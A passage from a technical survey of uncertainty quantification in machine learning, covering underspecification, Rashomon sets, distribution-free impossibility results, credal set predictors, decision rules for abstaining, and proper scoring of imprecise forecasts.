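The shared model's error also inflates the reported aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance. A prediction of 0.6 implies a variance from chance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The true variance from chance is 0.09 at A and 0.21 at B, or 0.15 on average. The remaining 0.09 is the prediction's squared error, since it is off by 0.3 at each input. More than a third of the reported aleatoric uncertainty is therefore model error, which a richer class would remove.

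Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this affects most popular measures of epistemic uncertainty, including those for neural networks. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Approximation error arises when the model class doesn't contain the true model. Estimation bias arises when it does, but training on limited data systematically produces a different model, often because regularisation penalises complicated solutions.

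Their example is an ensemble of networks fitted to a curve. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. The networks miss the oscillations in much the same way, so their agreement looks like low epistemic uncertainty, and they model the errors as noise. A user would conclude that more data on the left would be useless, although it would help most there.

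Jiménez and colleagues also object that common methods measure only part of the variation between models. Retraining a network from different random seeds shows how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how much it would change with a different sample of data.

Other recent papers also recognise the bias but offer no way to measure it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes it as a systematic uncertainty, which remains even with infinite data unless the modelling assumptions change. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting wind power, adds a separate bias term to the usual sum but acknowledges that it is hard to quantify in practice.

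Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, is more optimistic and proposes a test called epistemic calibration. The test groups inputs for which a system reports the same spread of predictions, then compares the mean of that spread with the frequency of positives in the group. Hoarau sees this as complementing the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, because users can trust a reported spread that passes the test even though nobody can estimate the bias at every input.

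The shared model passes the test, apart from sampling error, because it reports the same spread for every input, with a mean of 0.6, and 60% of the cases are positive. Hoarau states that the criterion averages over inputs with the same report. A system can therefore pass while being wrong at every input, but the test is still worth running because it catches other failures.

### Underspecification

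Large neural networks are closer to the second class, in which the probability for each input can be set freely. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

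Different models can fit the same data and predict different outcomes even when the model class is exactly right. In their simplest example, D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic from a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. By the model's equations, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In the simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

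A relative-likelihood set would work well here because it would keep both forecasts, and the user would see that the early data cannot determine the size of the peak. The danger comes from procedures that return only one forecast.

The same team found underspecification in every application it examined:

- Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Pairs of them disagreed on 16% of those images on average, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.
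- Two networks for detecting eye disease, differing only in the seed for the last stage of training, had nearly identical calibration on four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.
- A thousand linear models predicted eye pressure from genetic data about equally well for British people. How well a model did on that group was only weakly related to how well it did on other people, with a correlation of about 0.14.

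Another line of research studies such collections of models under the name "Rashomon sets", a term that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and alludes to a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) gives the usual definition, which keeps every model whose loss is at most ε above the lowest loss. If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood on the training data, this is the α-cut, with

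ε = log(1/α) / N

The two sets can have very different sizes, because researchers usually choose ε without reference to N. With 50,000 training examples, ε = 0.01 corresponds to an α of about 10⁻²¹⁷. Many studies also use a different loss. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for instance, uses the error rate on test data and compares each model with a chosen reference model. Findings about Rashomon sets therefore don't carry over directly to a set with α = 0.147.

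Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among near-best models about individual cases. One measure is ambiguity, roughly the share of cases whose label depends on which near-best model is used. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. It also finds that larger Rashomon sets (sets of near-best models) don't necessarily have more ambiguity, so counting plausible models is a poor substitute for comparing their predictions.

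*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing a whole Rashomon set is generally intractable. A sample may be enough, since in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small but varied sets of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million. This is encouraging for methods that train 20 networks, provided the networks are varied enough. But the same comparison with a much larger set isn't available for a large network.

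*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes removing the disagreement by correcting outliers in the data, using validation data to correct models that are biased near the input in question, and adjusting pairs of models that disagree there. Correcting a bias that validation data reveal is a good reason to narrow the set, because the labels are new evidence. At an input like C there are no such labels, so making the models agree would only remove the warning that the data leave the answer undecided.

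### The training procedure narrows the set

If the likelihood alone set the width, the credal set of a very flexible network would cover nearly the full range for any input unlike the training data. Real ensembles usually give much narrower sets, because training doesn't sample evenly from all the networks that fit. The starting weights, the optimiser, the regularisation and the stopping time all make some solutions more likely than others.

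The 2025 paper by Löhr and colleagues shows how much the credal set depends on how the networks are initialized. Networks initialized in the standard way give nearly equal probabilities to all classes at first. Their credal set is therefore narrow before they have learned anything, when it should be wide, and it is still small at the end of training. The paper's method corrects this by starting the networks with large biases, but the size of those biases is a design choice, set to 100 in the paper. Someone told only the value of α would not know about this choice or the effect of initialization.

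Larger models can also disagree less than smaller ones, although their flexibility alone would suggest the opposite. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seed. The models' predictions agreed early on, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

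Models may agree because they are all correct or because they share a bias. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fellaji and Pennerath in which measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew. Training favors some models over others, which acts like an unstated prior. That prior may be a good one, since networks often do well on new inputs, but it undercuts the claim that the likelihood method needs no prior.

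The assumption is easier to see in the October 2026 method of Löhr and colleagues, which uses a trained network's internal representation to count similar training examples. Suppose C has no similarity to B. If its similarity to A is 0.5, the 500 examples of A count as 250 observations, and the interval at C is 0.86 to 0.93. If its similarity to A is 0.01, with the same labels and α, they count as five, and the interval is 0.49 to nearly 1. The method can give an unfamiliar input a suitably wide interval, but only if the network doesn't represent that input as similar to familiar ones.

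### Barber's impossibility result

Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that no method can give narrow intervals without assuming something about how inputs relate to one another, except where the labels are nearly certain or inputs repeat.

Barber studies methods that take N examples, each with a single positive or negative label, and return an interval for the chance that a new input is positive. The methods must be distribution-free, meaning that the interval contains the true chance at least 95% of the time whatever process generated the data. This requirement is modest because the 95% is an average over new inputs, so a method may do badly at some of them. Barber shows that if each individual input has zero probability of turning up, the interval must also contain the label itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

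To see why, suppose the chance of a positive label is 0.5 at every input. Now suppose instead that a coin toss has fixed each input's label in advance, so the true chance is 0 at some inputs and 1 at the others. If no input repeats, the two cases can't be distinguished from the data, because each input shows only one label in either case. In the second case, the true chance equals the label, so the interval must contain the label 95% of the time. Because the method has no way to distinguish the cases, its interval must contain the label just as often in the first.

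If the true chance is 0.5 everywhere, this forces the average width to be at least 0.95, however large N is. A method that ignores the data could do as well by returning the full range 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise. If the true chance is 0.9 everywhere, Barber's formula gives a minimum average width of 0.75.

The full range at C is therefore not specific to relative likelihood. Universal inference, for example, is valid for a class of any size, but if the class contained every possible function, Barber's bound would apply and the intervals would have to be wide. The bound still allows narrow intervals when the chance is close to 0 or 1, or when the analyst assumes that similar inputs have similar chances. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

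Repeated inputs also make a difference, which is why A and B caused no difficulty. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that what matters is the number of distinct inputs, M, needed to account for most of the cases. If M is much smaller than N², intervals can narrow as the data grow, with a width roughly proportional to

M^(1/4) / N^(1/2)

If M is much larger than N², they cannot. With N = 1,000 examples, the threshold is around M = 1,000,000 equally likely inputs, where a sample contains 0.5 repeated pairs on average.

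Narrow intervals are thus possible even when most inputs never appear in training. Lee and Barber's method takes any fitted model, uses the repeated inputs to estimate its average error, and adds the same margin at every input. The guarantee holds on average, so the interval can be badly wrong at a rare input such as C. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly explains that, when predicting labels, a guarantee that holds at each input separately is straightforward if inputs take discrete values, but impossible without further assumptions if no input has a positive probability of recurring.

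### Calibrating on known distributions

Barber's result applies to data with one label per example. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses data in which each example has a distribution over labels. Its main source is ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The method trains an ordinary classifier on part of the data, then runs it on separate calibration examples and measures how far each prediction is from that example's known distribution. With 500 calibration examples and a target of 95%, it takes the 476th smallest distance as a radius. The credal set for a new input contains every distribution within that radius of the classifier's prediction. If the new input and the calibration examples come from the same source and their order carries no information, the set contains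 the true distribution at least 95% of the time on average.

This guarantee doesn't require a correct model. For example, the shared model predicts 0.6 everywhere, which is always off by 0.3. If the calibration data give the true rates for many cases of A and B, the radius is 0.3 and the interval at both inputs is 0.3 to 0.9. The interval contains both true rates, which lie at its endpoints. The method widens the interval to account for the model's bias, which the relative-likelihood threshold could not do.

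The calibration data require many human judgements. Javanmardi and colleagues set aside 500 examples from ChaosNLI, which represent 50,000 judgements. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues reserve 20% of the examples that have label distributions for calibration.

With one label per example, the method still runs, but the sets become very wide. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.9 at A and 0.3 at B, both exactly right, and each calibration case has a single label, 0 or 1. The distances are then 0.1 or 0.9 at A and 0.3 or 0.7 at B. For 90% coverage the radius is 0.7, so the sets run from 0.2 to 1 at A and from 0 to 1 at B. They are this wide because the method is covering labels, as any distribution-free method must by Barber's theorem. In simulations by Javanmardi and colleagues, the sets covered the true distribution in almost every setting even with one label per example, and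 they shrank as the number of labels increased.

Even with 100 judgements, the observed share is only an estimate, with a standard error of five percentage points if the true share is 50%. The basic guarantee therefore applies only to the observed distributions. To extend it to the true ones, Javanmardi and colleagues assume a limit on how far the noise usually moves the distances, then enlarge the radius accordingly. They leave open how to choose that limit in practice.

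The guarantee does not help at C either if C comes from a different source than the calibration data. With the simplest distance, the radius is the same everywhere, so the shared model's interval at C is also 0.3 to 0.9. The true rate there could be 0.05, and a reader could not tell from the interval's width that C is unfamiliar. Another version of the method predicts a spread of distributions for each input, so the size of the set can vary, but its guarantee is still an average over inputs from the same source.

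### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. The theory assumes that the real environment is too complicated to be in the learner's class of models, so its hypotheses are sets of distributions. A hypothesis can describe one part of the environment and leave the rest open, as in "every second digit of this sequence is 0", with no assumption about the other digits. Epstein and Schneider's urns, in which part of the contents changes unpredictably before each draw, have a similar structure.

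In the A, B and C example, a hypothesis could be that the rate at every input lies between 0.25 and 0.95 and can vary freely between inputs. This hypothesis fits both A and B, which no single shared probability does. It gives the interval 0.25 to 0.95 at all three inputs, which is correct at C only if the hypothesis also holds there.

The learner chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set is best, so its guarantees are about reward. Roughly, if one of the hypotheses is true, the learner should eventually do about as well as someone who knew that hypothesis and prepared for the worst case it allows. Kosoy's *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* (2025) develops this approach for repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, treating whatever cannot be learned as an opponent's move in a zero-sum game.

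*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical ones in the worst case, which is what they are designed for. Worst cases can be hard to compute, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies that problem.

The theory still needs at least one hypothesis to be true, but a set of distributions is easier to get right than a single one. The set of all distributions is always right, and its interval is 0 to 1 at every input, including A and B.

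## Rules for answering, listing or abstaining, and what imprecision costs

An infra-Bayesian learner picks the action with the best worst case. Other rules also turn a set of distributions into a choice, and different rules applied to the same credal set can produce different lists of answers, or even differ on whether to answer.

### Four rules and one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, a dog or a fox, and a classifier has two plausible models. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores 0.35. The expected score of an answer is therefore the probability that it is right.

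| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Lowest payoff | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Highest payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The credal set consists of the two models' predictions and every blend of them. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the standard rules for choosing with such a set. Four of those rules each give a different shortlist here.

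| Rule | It keeps an option if | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no other option's lowest payoff exceeds this option's highest | cat, dog, fox, abstain |
| Maximality | no other option does better under every distribution in the set | cat, dog, abstain |
| E-admissibility | the option does best under at least one distribution in the set | cat, dog |
| Γ-maximin | the option has the highest lowest payoff | abstain |

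Interval dominance uses only each option's lowest and highest payoffs. The best guaranteed payoff is 0.35, for abstaining, and every option can reach at least that, so nothing drops out. Maximality compares two options under the same distribution. Both models, and every blend of them, give cat exactly 0.1 more than fox, so fox drops out even though the two options' payoff intervals overlap.

E-admissibility also rules out abstaining. As the blend moves from model 1 to model 2, cat falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and dog rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They cross at 0.367, so at least one is always above 0.35, the value of abstaining. Γ-maximin still selects abstaining, because each of the three answers has a worst case below 0.35. Without the option to abstain, maximality and E-admissibility would keep the same two answers, cat and dog.

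Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. A Γ-maximin choice is also maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. With n options, interval dominance needs 2n optimisations over the credal set and maximality needs n² − n. For 1,000 classes, that is 2,000 optimisations versus 999,000, so Troffaes suggests interval dominance as a quick first pass.

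Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility over maximality, for a reason that applies to the photograph. If the system rolls a die to answer "cat" two-thirds of the time and "dog" one-third, its expected payoff is 0.367 under both models, which is more than abstaining earns. Abstaining is therefore maximal only if we rule out random answers. This argument should persuade someone placing many bets, but it is less persuasive for a patient whose diagnosis would depend on a die.

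The shape of the credal set now matters, although it made no difference to the efficiency score. A box with the same lowest and highest probabilities as the blends contains (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), under which fox is the best answer, and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), under which abstaining is best. If the box replaces the blends, maximality and E-admissibility keep all four options, because of distributions that no plausible model supports. Interval dominance and Γ-maximin depend only on the bounds here, so they give the same result for both sets.

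Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, a larger credal set never gives a shorter list, so lowering α can only add options. Γ-maximin usually returns a single option even with no evidence, and that option may change with α. This suits a system that has to act, but a system meant to show users what the data leave undecided needs one of the other three rules.

### The cost of a wrong answer

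The payoff of 0.35 for abstaining was arbitrary. A designer can derive it from the cost of a mistake, as Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) do in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, which also applies interval dominance to language models. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost κ, and abstaining earn 0. If the answer has probability p, its expected payoff is

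p − κ(1 − p) = p(1 + κ) − κ

Γ-maximin uses the lowest p in the credal set. The system should therefore answer only when the lower probability is at least

κ / (1 + κ)

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, κ is 1 and the system should answer only if the lower probability is at least 0.5. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much, κ is 9 and the lower probability must be at least 0.9. An answer with a lower probability of 0.8 has a worst-case expected score of 0.6 when κ = 1 and of −1 when κ = 9. The photograph's lower probability of 0.35 would justify answering only if κ were at most about 0.54, so the system abstained even though the penalty for a mistake was small.

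For the coin from the earlier sections, whether the system abstains can depend on how much data it has. After six heads in ten tosses, the plausible chances of heads at α = 0.147 run from 0.30 to 0.85, and the system abstains at κ = 1. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, they run from 0.57 to 0.63, and it predicts heads at the same κ. At κ = 9 it abstains in both cases.

Manchingal and colleagues varied κ for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 250 questions about short passages. As κ rose from 0.5 to 4, the share of questions the model answered fell from 54% to 16%, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 93% to 100%. The 100% figure is based on about 40 answers.

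They also compared the cost rule with plain interval dominance, which answers when only one option survives and has no κ to set. With κ = 1, the two rules made the same decision on at least 98.4% of questions in each of nine combinations of model and data set. An answer with a lower probability above 0.5 leaves less than 0.5 for any rival, so it dominates them all. The rules can differ only when several rivals share the remaining probability. If every plausible model gives three options 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, interval dominance answers, but the cost rule with κ = 1 abstains. A designer who picks interval dominance to avoid setting κ has in effect set it near 1, which is far too low for most medical uses.

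How cautious the cost rule is depends on the credal set. At α = 0.9, six heads in ten tosses give a lower probability of 0.53, so the system would predict heads at κ = 1 after all. A designer can make a system bolder by raising α or by lowering κ. Users can judge whether κ matches how bad a mistake would be for them, but few could judge α.

### Abstaining from chance and abstaining from disagreement

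A system may abstain because the outcome is too random or because its plausible models disagree, and only disagreement is a reason to ask for more data. The three inputs from the last section illustrate both cases. Input A was positive 450 times in 500, input B was positive 150 times in 500, and input C never appeared. With κ set to 4, the system gives an answer only if that answer's lower probability is at least 0.8.

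| Input | Chance of positive | Chance of negative | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.13 | answer "positive" |
| B | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.74 | abstain |
| C | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | abstain and ask for labels |

At B, even the most favourable plausible model gives "negative" a probability of only 0.74. Abstaining is right under every model in the set, so finding out which is true would not change the decision. At C, some plausible models make "positive" nearly certain and others make "negative" nearly certain, so a few labels could turn the abstention into an answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) proposes a method that uses the same reasoning to choose which examples to label, requesting labels where they can reduce the uncertainty.

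The upper probability therefore helps in judging whether to collect more labels, a use that the cost rule ignores. New labels for the same kind of input might help if an answer's interval contains the threshold κ/(1 + κ), but they are unlikely to help if no answer's upper probability reaches it. For example, at κ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, which lies inside the interval at A. The true rate there is exactly 0.9, so the interval would still contain the threshold after more labels, but the choice between answering and abstaining hardly matters because both have the same expected payoff.

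This test can mislead when the model class is misspecified. The class that gave every input the same probability put A's probability between 0.57 and 0.63. At κ = 4, a system using that class would abstain at A, and the test would indicate that more data wouldn't help, even though a richer class would let the system answer correctly nine times in ten.

Senge and colleagues built a classifier around the distinction in 2014. Hüllermeier and Waegeman believe this was the first work in machine learning to motivate it explicitly. The classifier uses relative likelihood without a threshold. For a coin, in the notation of *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), the plausibility of heads is

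π(heads) = the largest value, over all θ, of min[γ(θ), θ − (1 − θ)]

Heads is plausible to the degree that some model both fits the data and gives heads a clear lead over tails. The plausibility of tails is defined the same way, with the lead reversed. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two plausibilities, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger.

| Coin | π(heads) | π(tails) | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
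|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tossed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 heads in 10 tosses | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Known to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula puts the untested coin and the fair coin at opposite extremes, although both give "50%" as a single prediction. Nobody has to choose α, but taking the minimum assumes that a relative likelihood of 0.5 and a lead of 75% to 25% are the same degree of support. It is hard to see why those two scales should match.

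### What a correct list is worth

Comparing a classifier that can list several classes with one that always guesses a single class requires a way to score lists. The simplest is discounted accuracy, which gives 1/k to a list of k classes that contains the right one and 0 to a list that doesn't. On a fair coin, a classifier that always lists both sides scores 0.5 every time, and one that guesses scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so their averages are equal. Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) argue in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier* that we shouldn't treat the two as equal in medicine, where a list of every disease at least shows that the system couldn't narrow down the diagnosis.

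*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) attributes the preference to risk aversion. Its metric has an objective part and a part that depends on how much the user dislikes variable results. Someone indifferent to risk values a correct pair at 0.5. Someone who prefers a sure 0.5 to a gamble between 0 and 1 values it more highly, and researchers commonly set that value at 0.65 or 0.8.

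Let u be the value of a correct pair, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. Listing both beats guessing the likelier one when

u × (p₁ + p₂) > p₁

With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the condition is p₁ < u. At u = 0.65, the system should list both classes unless one has a probability of at least 65%. At u = 0.5, listing both is never better than guessing the more probable class.

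The condition involves only a single distribution, such as model 1 of the photograph, which gives cat 0.5, dog 0.1 and fox 0.4.

| Report | u = 0.5 | u = 0.65 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cat or fox | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Cat, dog or fox | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

At the two higher values of u, "cat or fox" is the best report even though the models don't disagree. At u = 0.8, even listing all three animals without looking at the photograph scores better than guessing "cat". A good score under this metric is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has recognised its own ignorance, since hedging against pure chance is rewarded equally. Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa report in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers* that a classifier which lists several classes when the top class depends on the prior gets more utility than its ordinary counterpart. A more demanding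 comparison would be with the ordinary classifier when it, too, can list several classes whenever its own probabilities imply that listing would raise its expected utility.

There is no single correct penalty for imprecision. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, by Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), proposes a metric that also leaves the trade-off between accuracy and precision to the user and applies to single predictions as well as credal sets.

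### Inferring the price from a user's choices

Few users could say offhand whether a correct pair is worth 0.65 or 0.8 to them. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) propose a procedure, in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, that infers the answer from a few comparisons. It pays a correct list of k classes

u(k) = (θ + (1 − θ)/k) / k

and a wrong list nothing. A correct pair earns (θ + 1)/4, so θ = 1, 1.6 and 2.2 give the familiar prices of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. The user's θ lies somewhere from 1 to 3. Below 1, lists would never pay, and above 3, a correct pair would be worth more than a correct single answer.

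The procedure starts at the midpoint, θ = 2, where a correct pair earns 0.75. It assembles a batch of test examples on which a user with that θ would be indifferent between two classifiers. For example, one classifier always names a single class and gets 80% of the batch right. The other, more cautious classifier names the right class alone on 65% and includes it in a pair on another 20%, so it also scores 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must have a θ above 2, so the next comparison tests 2.5. If the user prefers the other classifier, it tests 1.5. Each comparison roughly halves the remaining range.

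The procedure builds a batch by drawing real test examples at random and keeping each one that moves the point of indifference closer to the target. Users therefore judge actual predictions, which Lopes de Souza and colleagues think is easier for non-experts than judging percentages.

They tested the procedure on four tabular data sets (wine quality, types of glass, heart disease and student success) and two image collections (handwritten digits and items of clothing). A simulated user answered every comparison according to θ = 1.4, which gives a correct pair a score of 0.6. The procedure converged on all six data sets, stopping once the range was narrower than 0.05. The paper lists five rounds for each data set, with 4 to 12 examples per round.

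Lopes de Souza and colleagues conclude that a user would have to compare at most a dozen items, but that figure is for one round. Over the five rounds, the batches total 32 to 42 examples, which still seems bearable. A more serious limitation is that the simulated user never made a mistake or changed its standards. Each comparison permanently discards part of the range, so a real user with θ = 1.4 who misjudged the first batch could never get an estimate below about 2.

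The formula also does not account for what is in the list. If the picture shows a car, a user might prefer a list of three vehicles to "car or animal", although the formula gives the shorter list a higher score. A user might also find a long wrong list less harmful than a wrong single answer, because the list's length is a warning, but both score zero. The paper raises both points and leaves tests with real users to future work.

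### Experiments with small classifiers

For a small enough model, a computer can work out the consequences of the credal set almost exactly, instead of approximating the set with 20 trained networks. The usual choice is the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features of a case are independent once the class is known, so it needs only counts and a prior. The naive credal classifier replaces the prior with a set of priors and returns every class that passes the maximality test.

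Antonucci and colleagues' likelihood-based version drops the priors and keeps every naive Bayes model whose relative likelihood is at least α. They derived a formula for the highest likelihood compatible with each ratio between two classes' probabilities. Checking whether one class dominates another then requires evaluating the formula at 250 grid points.

In their simplest example, the data have two classes and one yes-or-no feature. Five of the six training cases with the feature belong to the first class, so the problem is the same as for a coin with five heads in six tosses. Equal odds have a relative likelihood of 0.23, so a new case with the feature gets a single class if α is above 0.23 and both classes if α is below it.

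If a class has 50 training cases and none of them has some feature, the best-fitting model gives that feature probability zero in that class. The model then rules the class out for any new case with the feature, however well everything else matches. Antonucci and colleagues avoid this by including the new case, without its label, in the likelihood, so a model that makes the new case impossible has zero likelihood. The set of plausible models therefore depends slightly on the case being classified, whereas in the basic method it depends only on the training data.

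They compared the two classifiers on simulated data with ten features, and on nine real data sets with 57 to 3,000 cases. Every task had two classes, so leaving a case open meant listing both. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes's single-class predictions on the cases left open.

| Data | Classifier | Answer rate | Accuracy on decided cases | Naive Bayes on open cases |
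|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 25 training cases | credal | 90.1% | 90.4% | 54.5% |
| | likelihood-based, α = 0.75 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 52.8% |
| Simulated, 100 training cases | credal | 97.9% | 90.5% | 51.2% |
| | likelihood-based, α = 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.6% | 51.4% |
| Hepatitis | credal | 95.3% | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| | likelihood-based, α = 0.75 | 95.4% | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Nine real data sets, average | credal | 96.3% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
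| | likelihood-based, α = 0.75 | 94.3% | 85.5% | 57.6% |

The hepatitis rows swap two numbers that appear to be reversed in the paper, which prints 84% as the accuracy on open cases and 60% as the discounted accuracy. The credal classifier gives the right class as its only answer in 82% of all cases, so its discounted accuracy can't be 60%. The arithmetic works once the two numbers are swapped.

Both classifiers are good at finding the hard cases, since naive Bayes does little better than a coin toss on the ones they leave open. Corani and Zaffalon, in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, found a similarly large drop in accuracy with an extended classifier that also handles missing values.

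Whether listing both classes is better than guessing depends on u, the credit given for a list. With 25 training cases, the likelihood-based classifier left 99 of every 1,000 simulated cases open. Guessing would have got about 52 of them right, for 52 points. Listing both classes earns 49.5 points at the lowest credit, u = 0.5, 64 at u = 0.65 and 79 at u = 0.8. A user indifferent to risk would have done slightly better with ordinary naive Bayes.

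When the two classifiers have the same answer rate, their other scores are nearly identical, so the relative-likelihood set has no advantage here over a set of priors. The credal classifier's set reflects only the prior's influence, which fades quickly as data accumulate, so its answer rate rose more steeply with sample size than the other classifier's. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, the range from priors worth at most two imaginary tosses was about thirty times narrower than the relative-likelihood interval at α = 0.147.

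Antonucci and colleagues found α = 0.75 by trial and error. With 21 free parameters, as in the simulated data, the resulting set will almost never contain the true model. But a choice between two classes depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Because this is a single quantity, Wilks's theorem applies with one degree of freedom, and α = 0.75 corresponds to roughly 55% confidence in large samples. This is much less than 95%, but enough to pick out cases that are close to even.

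The experiments omit an obvious comparison with naive Bayes abstaining on its own least confident cases, which needs no credal set. Antonucci and colleagues argue that this would work badly because naive Bayes counts correlated features as separate evidence, which makes its probabilities too extreme. That is plausible, but abstaining on a fixed share of cases only requires ranking them well by confidence, and they didn't test their claim.

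### Scoring a reported set

A classifier that computes its set from likelihoods has no reason to misreport it. A forecaster who is paid for a reported set might, and so might a network whose training rewards the sets it outputs. For a single probability, the Brier score solves this problem. The penalty for a forecast q of rain is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.6 expects a penalty of

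0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

and does best by reporting 0.6. A score is strictly proper if the honest report is always the unique best one in this way.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) tried to extend the score to intervals in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*. Their version applies the penalty to the upper probability of rain if it rains and to the lower probability if it stays dry. An interval of 0.5 to 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 for rain and 0.25 for a dry day. An interval of 0 to 1 gets no penalty either way, so forecasters do best by reporting it whatever they believe. They prove that no other single-number score succeeds either.

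Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give a short proof in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's own set. Suppose one forecaster, Ada, has no idea about the chance of rain, so her honest report is "0 to 1". Another, Ben, is sure that it is exactly 0.6.

Ada's set includes 0.6, so if the chance is 0.6, "0 to 1" must score at least as well on average as "0.6". Ben's honest report, "0.6", must also score at least as well on average as any other report when the chance is 0.6. The two reports therefore tie, and Ben could report "0 to 1" without lowering his average score, which contradicts strict propriety. The same argument works for every other probability Ben might hold. Taken further, it leaves only scores that are the same for every report, at least among reports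 that don't rule out any outcome.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, the philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of James Joyce's views are incompatible. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that rational beliefs can be sets of probabilities.

Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their own theorem by replacing the single-number score with one that has several components in a fixed order of priority. A later component matters only if the earlier ones tie. This score makes honesty strictly best for forecasters who choose by Γ-maximin.

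A follow-up by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keeps the ordinary score and examines which single forecasts the forecaster would consider acceptable under different decision rules. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the forecaster's set, even if the set has gaps. Under maximality, forecasts in the gaps are acceptable too. Under Γ-maximin, only one forecast is acceptable, and for the Brier score it is the point of the interval closest to 0.5. Someone who believes the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 would report 0.6, which doesn't reveal the rest of the interval. Under the other two rules, the acceptable forecasts can reveal the whole set, but the score rewards only one forecast at a time, so the forecaster has no incentive to report the others.

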